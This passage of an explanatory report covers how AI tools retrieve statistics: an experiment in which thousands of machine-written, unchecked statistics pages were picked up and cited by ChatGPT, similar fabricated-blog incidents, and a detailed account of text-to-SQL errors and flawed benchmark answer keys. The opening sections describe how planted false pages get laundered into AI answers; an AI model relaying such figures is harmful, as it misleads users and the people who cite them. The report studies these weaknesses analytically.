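Retrieval also relies on the pages being true. In *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026), Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at Peec AI, tested what happens when they aren't. Peec AI sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, so it benefits from the idea that publishing statistics gets a site cited. In March 2026, Yesilyurt bought a new domain, stateglobe.com, and had GPT-4.1 write about 50,000 pages of statistics on marketing, e-commerce and web technology in 200 countries. This took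 one day, and he checked none of the numbers. The site cost about $50, including 15,000 list articles he added later.

His launch post, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), gives somewhat different details. It describes a site with 60,000 pages, one for each combination of 300 topics and 200 countries, and lists the model as the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Each page had five "key statistics", which would make 300,000 invented numbers.

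Google indexed almost the whole site within a week, but two search updates soon made the pages nearly invisible in its results. ChatGPT kept using them. In the 30 days before Yesilyurt's October article, the agent that opens pages while ChatGPT answers a user made about 72,000 requests to the site. ChatGPT had also sent it more than 10,000 visits since March, and over 330 other domains linked to it, including Shopify and DHL. Yesilyurt writes in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026) that his numbers had appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article and an Indian business publication.

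Embeddings and keyword scores measure how well a page fits the question, and an invented page can fit better than a real one. According to Yesilyurt, ChatGPT turns a question into several searches, collects and reranks candidates, and opens a handful of pages. One of his pages has the address "brazil/seo-budget-allocation-statistics", which is a nearly perfect match for a question about how Brazilian companies divide their search marketing budgets. The page may also have little competition, because few people, if any, have measured this.

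However, ChatGPT can open a page and then leave it out of the answer, so 72,000 requests do not mean 72,000 answers with false numbers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* that outsiders cannot verify the measurements, that Yesilyurt tested only ChatGPT, and that he does not identify the academic article or the financial group. Yesilyurt also put a notice on the homepage telling human visitors that the site was an AI-generated experiment, but he deliberately encoded it so that crawlers could not read it, and ChatGPT never received the warning. The notice does suggest that he was not trying to deceive people.

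Others without a product to sell have found similar weaknesses. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, describes a BBC journalist who published a blog post of invented facts that ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers made up a concept and wrote about it on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers had little success with other topics. That suggests false pages do best where no true pages compete with them, which would make obscure statistics more vulnerable than widely reported ones such as unemployment rates.

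Yesilyurt calls the spread of his numbers "citation laundering". Someone copies a figure from ChatGPT into a report, someone else cites the report, and the figure looks more reliable each time. It also becomes harder to expose, because a fact-checker who suspects that a chatbot made it up will search for a source and find one. ChatGPT may even have copied the figure correctly and linked to the right page. Cornelißen suggests that developers restrict retrieval to a list of trusted sources, which would have kept stateglobe.com out but would also exclude many small sites that have good data.

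### What text has that tables lack

For some questions, text is the better source, or the only one. The Delta Dental survey is the right source for a question about the insured people who took part, though a poor one for a question about all adults in Connecticut. A reader is more likely to find it in a news article than in a public database. The same is true of many figures that companies mention in the notes to their accounts, and of one-off surveys that researchers report in papers without publishing the data in a form that software can query.

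Text can also explain why a number is missing. A query for the CDC's 2023 dental figures would return nothing, which could mean that nobody asked the question, that nobody has loaded the data yet, or that the query is misspelled. The BenefitsPRO article gives the reason, so a model that retrieves it can explain the gap to the user.

Definitions and caveats are also mostly in prose. ChatGPT's count of 25 extreme weather events out of 219 was misleading only because the caveat was missing. A table with columns for "events" and "intensified by climate change" could hold both numbers correctly and still lead to the same mistake. Some databases store such notes alongside the values, but a query returns them only if it is written to include them.

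## Turning a question into a database query

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. Retrieving Connecticut's 0.7519 took one short line of SQL because the answer was in a single cell of one table. Many questions need a calculation or data from several tables, which creates more opportunities for errors in the query.

Take a made-up state with two counties, where someone asks in 2025, "What share of adults in this state saw a dentist last year?" The state's database has no figure for the state as a whole, but a table named `visits_2024` has one for each county:

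| county | adults | saw_dentist |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900000 | 0.60 |
| B | 100000 | 0.80 |

A second table, `clinics`, lists the state's dental clinics:

| clinic | county |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B |

### From the question to the rows

The model first chooses tables and columns, a step called schema linking. "Last year" matches `visits_2024`, "adults" matches the column `adults`, and "saw a dentist" matches `saw_dentist`. The word "dentist" might also match `clinics`, which isn't needed to answer the question.

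Finding the right tables and columns is easy when a database has only two tables. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) used a database with 25 tables and 304 columns, and some company databases have tens of thousands of columns. Names don't always make the differences clear. *SQLens* (2025) gives the example of a question about average salaries by department when the database has both a `dept` table and a `department` table. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and some don't.

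Next, the model matches words in the question to values in the data, because a filter finds a row only if it uses the value as the database stores it. If the user asks about "County B" and the table stores only the letter B, the filter `county = 'County B'` matches nothing. The schema may not help, because it often describes columns without listing their contents. *FlexSQL* (Pham, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about patents in materials science, for a database with 48 tables and no table or column of that name. The relevant patents have codes from MS-01 to MS-09 in a column called `field_code`, which a model can discover only by looking at the data. *DualSQL* (2026) describes a tool for finding such values that tolerates inexact matches and returns up to five stored values per column.

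The model then writes the query token by token, as it writes any other text. `FROM` names the main table, `JOIN` attaches another, `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and `SELECT` lists the columns or calculations to return. For harder questions, Estévez and colleagues have the model break the task into steps before it writes the SQL.

When the database runs the query, it returns either rows or an error message. If there is an error, the software passes the message back to the model, which tries again. In an example from *MARS-SQL* (2025), a model wrote a table's name as `fprm`, received an error, changed it to `frpm` and got the data. In tests by Estévez and colleagues, this process fixed all of Claude Opus 4.6's execution errors except one undefined column and the queries that timed out after two minutes. It didn't fix queries that ran but returned something other than what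 the user wanted.

*TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes "syntax errors", where the database rejects the query, from "semantic errors", where the query runs but returns the wrong data. A person can find a semantic error only by checking the result or comparing it with a known answer. In one of the paper's examples, a query ending in `LIMIT 1` returns a single row even though the user wanted to see ties.

If the query succeeds, the model receives the rows and writes the answer. Here the query should return a single value, 0.62, which the model must report as 62%, not 0.62%.

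### Translating once or exploring first

In the simplest systems, the model receives the question and the schema and writes one query without first looking at the data. An agent takes several turns before it submits a final query. In *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), it can inspect the schema, look up background knowledge, run trial queries and ask the user for clarification. In *APEX-SQL* (2026), the agent forms hypotheses about the data and tests them against the database.

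For the dentist question, an agent with the tools from *FlexSQL* might start by listing the tables. It would then request the columns of `visits_2024` with a few sample values, and learn from a value like 0.60 that `saw_dentist` is a fraction. It would also check `clinics` and find that the table lists clinics rather than patients. Before writing the final query, it might run `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits_2024` to confirm that there is one row for each of the two counties.

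Many systems fall between these designs. They select tables at the start, write a query, and go back to the database only to repair the query. Pham and colleagues argue that this makes early mistakes permanent, because repairing the SQL won't bring back a table the system left out. They tested two other systems on the patent question, which also asked how many earlier patents each patent cites. One missed the table with the technology codes and returned every patent filed in the first quarter of 2014. The other found the codes but combined three tables of citations, and its counts were about ten times too high.

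Pham and colleagues also tested exploration with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. They gave it either a single tool for running queries or their full set of exploration tools, with instructions for using them. The full set raised its benchmark score from 57.7% to 66.0%, but also increased the average time per question by a third, to nearly five minutes. The agent could already list tables and values with the single query tool, so the gain probably comes from exploring more systematically rather than from access to the data.

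Exploring the database can't settle what the user meant. "Earlier patents" might or might not include foreign patents and pending applications. *FlexSQL* drafts several plans based on different readings, runs them all, and chooses the result that most of them produce. Voting works well for removing scattered mistakes, but for an ambiguous question it only picks the most common reading. OpenAI's internal agent asks the user when a request is unclear. If nobody answers, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question with no dates.

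The agent investigates when a result looks wrong, such as when a faulty join or filter returns zero rows, but a semantic error often produces a result that looks fine.

### Four queries for the dentist question

The share for the whole state is the number of adults who saw a dentist divided by the number of adults:

`SELECT SUM(adults * saw_dentist) / SUM(adults) FROM visits_2024`

In county A, 60% of 900,000 adults is 540,000. In county B, 80% of 100,000 adults is 80,000. The total is 620,000 out of a million, so the query returns 0.62, or 62%.

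A shorter query averages the two percentages:

`SELECT AVG(saw_dentist) FROM visits_2024`

The query returns 70% because it gives county B the same weight as county A, even though B has a ninth as many adults. This is the correct share for the average county, but that is a different question from the one asked.

A model might also bring in `clinics` because the question mentions a dentist:

`SELECT SUM(v.adults * v.saw_dentist) / SUM(v.adults) FROM visits_2024 v JOIN clinics c ON v.county = c.county`

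The letters `v` and `c` are abbreviations for the two tables. As PostgreSQL's *Table Expressions*, from the manual of a widely used database system, explains, such a join produces one row for every matching pair. County B matches three clinics, so it appears three times:

| county | adults | saw_dentist | clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900000 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 100000 | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | 100000 | 0.80 | 3 |
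| B | 100000 | 0.80 | 4 |

The formula is still right, but the query now counts county B's adults three times. It reports 780,000 people who saw a dentist among 1.2 million adults and returns 65%.

The last query joins the tables and averages the percentages:

`SELECT AVG(v.saw_dentist) FROM visits_2024 v JOIN clinics c ON v.county = c.county`

This is the average of one 0.60 and three copies of 0.80, which is 75%.

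All four queries run without an error message, and their results are believable because they lie within the range of real values for US states in 2024.

Joining a table that the question doesn't need is common enough that *ErrorLLM* (2026) lists it as one of 12 types of SQL error. But some questions do need both tables. If the user wants the share of adults only in counties that have a dental clinic, the query has to check that a clinic exists without attaching each clinic to the county. The filter `WHERE county IN (SELECT county FROM clinics)` does this and keeps one row per county.

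Database specialists call this kind of duplication a fan trap. In *Grain Theory*, Karayannidis (2026) describes a sales report that combines two tables. One lists each customer's revenue by sales channel and date, and the other lists units sold by product and date. If a customer buys three products through two channels on the same day, a join on customer and date pairs every channel with every product, which triples the revenue and doubles the units sold. *A Decade of Systems for Human Data Interaction* (2025) mentions a similar problem in advertising, where analysts often join users to the ads they have seen, so each figure about a user repeats for every ad.

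Karayannidis points out that tests on small samples can easily miss the problem. If each county in the made-up state had one clinic, the third query would return the correct 62%. If county A had three clinics and county B had one, the query would return 60.7%. A developer could therefore test the query, find that it works, and get wrong answers after a new clinic opens. An ordinary join would also drop any county without a clinic from the result.

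The inputs to these queries (the 60%, the 80% and the adult populations) all come from the database. Querying a structured database thus replaces invented values with real values that are wrongly selected or used in the wrong calculation.

This is an improvement because people can inspect a query. Someone who wonders about the 65% can see `JOIN clinics` in the SQL and ask what it's for. They can also run `SELECT SUM(v.adults)` on the joined tables, which returns 1.2 million adults, although the state has only one million.

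Inspection has limits, however. The dentist queries fit on one or two lines, but Xu and colleagues show one of more than 180 lines and say it isn't easy to know whether it joins the right tables. Karayannidis doubts that a human reviewer or a code-writing AI can reliably track duplicated rows through a long chain of calculations. The check on the number of adults also works only for someone who knows roughly how many adults the state has.

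### Errors that still return a number

The table lists common ways a query can be wrong, or its result misread, without any warning. The first example uses KFF's figures for Connecticut, and the others use the made-up state.

| Error | Example | Result | When an error message appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | The share for men instead of all adults | 73.0% instead of 75.2% | If the column doesn't exist |
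| Wrong filter | Only county A | 60% instead of 62% | If the filter breaks the rules of SQL |
| Duplicated rows | A join to `clinics` | 65% instead of 62% | If that part of the query allows only one row |
| Wrong denominator | Dividing by two counties instead of a million adults | 70% instead of 62% | In some systems, if the denominator is zero |
| Missing values | County B's share is blank | 54% | Almost never |
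| Wrong unit | A fraction read as a percentage | 0.62% instead of 62% | Never |
| Wrong year | `visits_2022` instead of `visits_2024` | The share for 2022 | If that table doesn't exist |

Error messages catch only special cases of some of these mistakes, because the database checks whether it can run the query and has no access to the question. Repairing a query after an error can even hide a problem. Suppose the model adds the column `county` to the third query to list results by county. Both tables have a `county` column, so the database rejects the query as ambiguous. The model changes `county` to `v.county` and the query runs, but county B still has three rows.

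Missing values are perhaps the least obvious error in the table. Databases mark a missing value as null, and PostgreSQL skips nulls when it adds up a column. If county B has no survey result, the first query counts 540,000 people who saw a dentist but divides by all one million adults. The result is 54%, as if nobody in county B had seen a dentist. The averaging query returns 60%, which is correct for county A, but a careful answer would include the caveat that this figure doesn't cover the rest of the state.

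If no rows match, PostgreSQL returns null for a sum, not zero or an error. A model that reads this as "no data" can abstain. But programmers often use SQL's `COALESCE` function to replace nulls with zeros. A query that does this would return 0% as the share of adults who saw a dentist.

Filters can also be wrong in subtle ways. *ErrorLLM* gives the example of a search for pupils in grade 3 with more than 90 points in maths or English. The condition `Grade = 3 AND Math > 90 OR English > 90` looks right, but SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the query also returns pupils from other grades who scored above 90 in English. The two score conditions need brackets around them.

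People who know SQL also make such mistakes. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found several in queries that human annotators wrote as reference answers for benchmarks. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the query used a column for K-12, which includes kindergarten. Another asked for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The annotators entered the latitude first in a database function that expects the longitude first, so the query searched in north-western Ukraine.

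It is less clear which errors are most common. Estévez and colleagues found that, for questions of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 got exactly the right columns 72% of the time but exactly the right rows only 44% of the time. They suggest that rows are harder because finding them requires getting all the joins and filters right at once. This pattern is tentative because it reversed for hard questions, where the model got the rows right 59% of the time and the columns 49%, and because the whole test had only 110 questions.

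Anthropic (2026), by contrast, reports that when its own staff use Claude to query company data, most wrong answers have one of three causes: the agent picks the wrong field among many similar ones, relies on outdated data or definitions, or fails to find information that exists. Anthropic says that writing the SQL is trivial once the agent has the right fields and knows how to use them.

The difference may come from the size of the databases. The astronomical database has 304 columns, whereas a large company's may have millions of fields, some of them similar. Counts of "active users", for example, might include or exclude fraudulent accounts and could cover different periods. National statistics databases are probably more like the company's, because agencies publish many similar series.

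Anthropic also describes several safeguards, but none fully catches a wrong answer that looks plausible and that its users don't object to.

### Mathematica's test with census data

Mathematica tested how well models perform calculations on real survey data. Its 35 tasks used the American Community Survey's Public Use Microdata Sample, a file of individual survey records from the US Census Bureau. To calculate a percentage from these records, an analyst has to select the right people, apply the survey weights, and divide. Ignoring the weights can change the answer considerably, as with the dental visits in western North Carolina. Some tasks required descriptive figures such as percentages, and others required causal inference, which estimates the effect of one thing on another.

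Each model worked under two conditions. In the first, it had to reason without the data and without running code. In the second, it wrote Python code, ran it on the data, and could revise its work after seeing the output.

| | Reasoning only | Running code on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive tasks | Large errors | 75% to 92% correct, depending on the model |
| Causal tasks | Large errors | Wider differences between models; ChatGPT 5.1 got 100% |

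Mathematica's announcement gives no percentages for reasoning alone. It concludes that running code is essential, which is surely right for this kind of work, but the test doesn't isolate the benefit of code because the reasoning-only condition also withheld the records needed to calculate a weighted share. A correct answer under that condition would mainly suggest that the model had memorised a published figure, and Mathematica says the condition served primarily as a check for such leaks. A third condition, with the data in the prompt but no code, would have shown how much the data and the code each contributed.

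In the more informative tests, where the models had the right dataset and could run code, they still got between 8% and 25% of the descriptive tasks wrong. They wrote Python rather than SQL, but a wrong filter or a forgotten weight causes the same error in either language. There were at most 35 tasks of any one type, so the best and worst models may differ by only six tasks or fewer. The ranking of models is therefore less reliable than the finding that all of them made mistakes.

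Poorly labelled variables and weak documentation also lowered accuracy across models. Running code can prevent arithmetic errors, but a model can still misinterpret an unclear column name.

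## Benchmarks for text-to-SQL and the errors in them

A text-to-SQL benchmark pairs each question with a database that holds the answer and a gold query, the reference query that counts as correct. On BIRD, one of the most widely used benchmarks, the best system in August 2026 got the same result as the gold query for 82% of the questions. A University of Illinois audit found errors in the gold queries, the questions or the accompanying notes for more than half of the BIRD examples it covered. The 82% is therefore only a rough guide to how often the system is right.

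### Execution accuracy

Most benchmarks now measure execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query. For N questions,

execution accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(Pᵢ, Dᵢ) = R(Gᵢ, Dᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the model's query for question i, Gᵢ is the gold query, Dᵢ is the database, and R is the result of running a query on that database. Each question adds 1 to the sum if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise.

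Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) discuss two alternatives in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. Comparing the text of the queries would reject correct queries that are written differently. Requiring equal results on every possible database would be ideal, but no general method can decide that for all SQL queries.

Execution accuracy can pass a wrong query. The query with the needless join to `clinics`, for example, would pass if each county in the made-up state had exactly one clinic. Alrashed and colleagues found a real case in a BIRD question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. The gold query counts rows when it should count distinct city names. The two counts match for Orange County because each of its cities appears once, but for Loudoun County the gold query would count 36 cities instead of 16.

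Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that errors like this often show only when the data contains duplicates or missing values. A benchmark's single fixed database may have neither in the right place, so their software generates extra test databases to expose the difference. *SpotIt* describes a similar tool that searches for a database on which the two queries return different results.

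It is uncertain how often a wrong query passes by luck. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports a search, run while training a model, for databases on which the model's query and the gold query give different results. The search found such a database for 32.8% of the queries whose results had originally matched. In one case, the gold query averaged a customer's order totals and the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched only because each of this customer's orders contained a single item.

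This doesn't mean that a third of the answers marked correct on leaderboards are wrong, because the queries came from a model in training and the search can construct data that would rarely occur in practice. Each query also returned the expected result from the stored data. The errors would appear later, when the data changed or somebody reused the query for another customer.

Execution accuracy can also mark a correct query as wrong, most obviously when the gold query is itself wrong. A question in KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark, asks how many acres burned in North Carolina in 2006, but the gold query filters for `NY`, so a model that selects North Carolina loses the point.

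Two reasonable queries for the same request can return different results. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for a list of customers, which could mean their names, their ID numbers or both. Most evaluation programs accept only one version. They also differ in how they handle extra columns, row order and empty results, so the same query can pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

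BIRD compares query results as sets, so it ignores row order and duplicate rows. Zhu and Choi note that this doesn't suit every question. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, a valid pair fails unless the gold query returned the same pair. A query that should list the top five products in order passes even if it returns them in the wrong order.

### From Wikipedia tables to company warehouses

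WikiSQL (2017) contains questions about single tables from Wikipedia, so its queries need no joins. Spider (2018) uses databases with several tables each and tests whether a model can handle a database it hasn't trained on. It has 200 databases from 138 subject areas, according to *Every Step Counts* (2026).

BIRD, released in 2023, put more weight on the data itself. Its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 questions on 95 databases with 33.4 gigabytes of data, much of it in its original untidy format. A lap time in a motor racing database, for example, may be stored as text, which sorts differently from a number.

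Many BIRD questions come with a note of background knowledge, for example that a certain kind of loan requires the account type "OWNER". These notes help a lot. On the 2024 leaderboard, an IBM system scored 67.86% with the notes and 57.13% without. People who ask a chatbot for a statistic rarely provide this kind of background.

Spider 2.0 (2024) moved to the data warehouses that companies use. Its databases have 812 columns on average, and its queries often run to more than 100 lines. When *Spider 2.0* appeared, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of the benchmark, has 547 examples, all on the commercial data platform Snowflake.

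The benchmarks above require the model to answer each question as written. *BIRD-INTERACT* adds a simulated user whom the model can ask for clarification. Each of its 600 tasks has an ambiguous part and a follow-up request. The conversation follows a fixed pattern in one setting, while in the other the model decides when to ask the user and when to explore the database. Some tasks require changing the data as well as reading it.

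LiveSQLBench releases new material over time, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Its large version has 480 tasks on 18 databases, each with about 54 tables and 1,000 columns, and it also tests whether models can adapt when business rules change. But it still grades ordinary data requests by comparing their results with a gold query's, and new gold queries can also contain errors.

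### Scores in 2026

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on BIRD rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports scores of 80.04% for Google's specialised system, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most leading entries combine the model with software that selects tables, repairs queries and chooses among several attempts. According to Google Cloud, BIRD has a separate track that restricts such software in order to measure the model alone.

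A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 reach the mid-80s on a corrected version of the benchmark. Their own model, trained on corrected examples, reached 93.0% using the most common result from 16 attempts. They call this human-level, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the people answered questions from BIRD's original test set, while the model answered 498 corrected questions from a different part of the benchmark.

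The top three scores on Spider 2.0-Snow were 90.31, 86.28 and 84.10 by May 2026, according to the leaderboard of XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark. That is a large rise from 21.3% in 2024, even allowing for differences between the versions of the benchmark.

### The Illinois audit

In January 2026, Jin, Zhu and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an audit of BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. Mini-Dev is a selection of 500 BIRD examples, 498 of them unique. For Spider 2.0-Snow, the team could check only the 121 examples with public gold queries.

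They worked in three stages. First, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined each example. It ran queries on the database to test individual parts of the gold query, such as a filter or a join, and then wrote a report. This cost $0.44 per example for BIRD and $1.11 for Spider 2.0-Snow.

Two of the researchers independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports for BIRD and 70 of 79 for Spider 2.0-Snow.

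Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. They also added errors that the data company Arcwise had found in an earlier review of BIRD. This raised the totals to 263 and 76.

They sorted the errors into four patterns. An example can have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

| Error pattern | An instance | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
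|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | A range includes its end points, but the question excludes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | A query about schools includes school districts | 152 | 44 |
| The query or note gets the subject wrong | Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind don't count as finishers | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
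| Examples with any error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

It can be hard to say exactly where an error lies, as with the question about schools' enrolment in grades 1 through 12, whose gold query also counts kindergarten. The annotators noted that grades 1 through 12 "means K-12", so a model that follows the note gets credit for answering a different question, while a model that leaves out kindergarten may be marked wrong.

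The corrected version, which Zhu and Choi reproduce, changes the question to ask about K-12. It also adds a missing filter to the gold query, because the table lists districts as well as schools. The example is now consistent, but it still doesn't provide an answer for someone who wants to exclude kindergarten.

To find out how such errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for their own tests. They corrected 48, of which 41 needed a new gold query, 19 a new question and 17 a new note. In six cases they also added rows to the database so that a wrong query could no longer return the right result by chance.

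They then ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. Twelve improved and four got worse. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score rose slightly, because other agents gained much more.

Some of CHESS's correct queries had originally been marked wrong. In 12 cases, it gained a point after the researchers changed only the gold query, and in 11 of them its query matched the corrected one. For five of the 12, the annotators had left out the SQL keyword `DISTINCT` and counted duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, had made the same mistake on two questions and received credit for it. Another 14 of CHESS's gains came on examples where the question or note had also changed, so part of its improvement may reflect clearer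 questions rather than fairer marking.

Jin and Zhu also compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with rankings on the full development set. The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was 0.32.

### How much of the audit holds up

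The audit counts an ambiguous question as an error even if the gold query is a sensible reading of it. That is fair to the models, since the question doesn't establish which reading will be marked correct, but it makes the headline error rate sound worse than it is. Even if ambiguity were the only fault in all 78 ambiguous BIRD examples, the other 185 flagged examples, or 37% of the benchmark, would still contain some other error. The same calculation for Spider 2.0-Snow gives 48%.

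The share of gold queries that are wrong is lower still. The Illinois group released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. It changed 26.5% of the gold queries in the full version and 16.1% in the version that keeps the questions and notes as written. These figures are a better guide than 52.8% to how often the benchmark's "right answer" is wrong.

Alrashed and colleagues at Google, who didn't take part in the audit, reached a similar range by another method. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent small databases with known answers and flagged gold queries that failed on them. After checking a random sample of the flagged queries by hand, they estimated that 349 gold queries in BIRD's development set were faulty or belonged to ambiguous questions, with a 99% confidence interval of 202 to 467. That is about 23% of the set, and it's a minimum because they didn't sample the unflagged queries.

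The audit may also have missed errors, since nobody systematically reviewed the examples that the agent passed. Zhu and Choi later had experts examine every example in a sample of BIRD's training data, and found that a similar AI reviewer had caught only 24.5% of the errors. The audit may have counted some correct examples as errors too, since the people who confirmed the errors had also written the audit, and the agent's report may have swayed them. In the later project, experts had to examine each example before reading the report.

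The Spider 2.0-Snow figure is out of date. Jin and Zhu used the gold queries from 20 August 2025, and the benchmark's team updated them on 29 October. An earlier draft by Jin, Choi and colleagues gave an error rate of 66.1% (80 of the 121 examples), so a few verdicts must have changed on review. The other 426 examples may have a higher or lower error rate than the public ones.

Neither benchmark team appears to have published a direct reply. XLANG Lab says on its leaderboard page that it continually checks its evaluation metrics, so scores may change slightly, but the questions stay fixed. BIRD's team has invited reports of wrong gold queries since June 2023 and released a cleaner development set that September. GPT-4 scored 49.15% on the cleaner set, up from 46.35% on the original, with no change to the model. Mini-Dev, described as "500 high-quality examples", came out in June 2024, so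 the errors the audit found in it survived this cleaning.

The evidence that rankings can change is stronger than the evidence for the new rankings themselves. Each of the 100 questions is worth one percentage point, and several agents may be only a few points apart. With 16 agents, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7. These results don't establish that CHESS is the best agent, but first place on the original leaderboard is not a good reason to choose an agent either.

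The human score on BIRD, 92.96%, is hard to reconcile with the audit. If 16% of the gold queries are wrong, a person who always wrote the correct query would match only about 84% of them, unless some wrong gold queries happened to return the right result. The published score doesn't explain the gap. The test set may have fewer errors than Mini-Dev, wrong gold queries may often return the right result, or the people may have misread the questions in the same ways as the annotators.

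The 90% score on Spider 2.0-Snow raises the same doubt. If the current gold queries were as faulty as the audited ones, a system could hardly reach 90% without reproducing many of their errors. The October update may have removed most of these errors. Developers may also have learned the benchmark's unstated requirements. In seven of the audited examples, a query had to delete quotation marks from the output to pass, although nothing in the question indicated this.

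### How the best models still fail

Errors in benchmark data also affect models trained on it. Zhu and Choi found at least one error in 61% of about 2,500 BIRD training examples. Training the open model Kimi-K2.6 on the original data lowered its accuracy on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev by 7 and 5 percentage points. Training it on a far smaller set of corrected examples raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5 points. In a related test, a model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. Other benchmarks also use BIRD's material, including ClaimDB, which tests fact-checking.

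Zhu and Choi then examined the failures of their best model, the one that reached 93.0%. There were 64 cases across the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear what to return, or in what form | 20 | 31% |
| Unclear what to include in a count or filter | 15 | 23% |
| Unclear which column or value the question means | 9 | 14% |
| Model missed a necessary filter or misunderstood a column | 12 | 19% |
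| Model made an error in a join, output or calculation | 5 | 8% |
| Model ignored the note | 3 | 5% |

The first three rows cover ambiguous questions, which make up 69% of the failures. One question asks about "Fresno schools", and Fresno is both a city and a county in California. The gold query uses the county, but the model used the city. Another asks for the ratio of male in-patients to outpatients. The gold query gives a percentage, but the model gave a plain ratio.

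The other 31% are the model's own mistakes. For a question about the average price per item, it divided the sum of the prices by the number of items, even though the `Price` column already held the price of a single unit. It should have multiplied each price by the amount sold before adding up the results. More often, it left out a filter that the data required, such as one that excludes rows without a school name.

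These shares come from an unusually accurate model that had been trained on BIRD-style questions. Two of the researchers classified its failures, and calling a failure ambiguous makes the model look better than calling it a mistake. The cases cover only 43 different questions, because the model failed 21 of them in both versions of the benchmark.

The failures at an earlier stage of training followed a different pattern. In 8 of 33 (24%), the model ignored the note that came with the question. One note defined "sodium-free" recipes as those with zero sodium, but the model counted everything below 5. US food labels may use the term for anything under 5 milligrams per serving, so the model had replaced the database's definition with a common one, a mistake that would be easy to make with official statistics too.

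### What a score means for one statistic

A system that is right 93% of the time gets about one answer in 14 wrong, and the score doesn't identify which ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten figures in a short report are right is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. At 82% accuracy, the chance is about 14%.

A user's question may be much easier or harder than the average benchmark question. When Alrashed and colleagues ran an advanced query-writing system on BIRD, it matched the gold query on 64% of questions rated simple and 48% of those rated challenging. Looking up Connecticut's dental visit rate in a single table would be a simple question.

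The database matters even more. Zhu and Choi tested the same systems on the fully corrected Mini-Dev and on 135 problems from Spider 2.0 that run on the database software SQLite:

| System | Corrected BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0 on SQLite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch with GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 34.1% |
| GenaSQL with GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 34.8% |
| Zhu and Choi's model based on Qwen3 | 88.8% | 37.0% |

Faulty gold queries in Spider 2.0 may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. A system that does well on tidy databases with helpful notes can fail most of the time on a large warehouse, so a BIRD score can't be assumed to hold for a statistical agency's database with thousands of similar series.

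A user may also judge the failures differently from a researcher. An extra column in a correct list of customers wouldn't matter to them, but other failures matter more than the classification suggests. Someone who wants the figure for Fresno County and receives the one for the city has the wrong number, even though Zhu and Choi would call the model's reading defensible.

In a summary of their audit, Jin and Zhu advise people choosing a system to check the benchmark's data and look at the cases where the system fails. An organisation can also test a system on its own database with questions whose answers it already knows. Such a test needs to be fairly large, because even if a system answers all 50 questions in a representative sample correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

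## Connecting language models to official statistics

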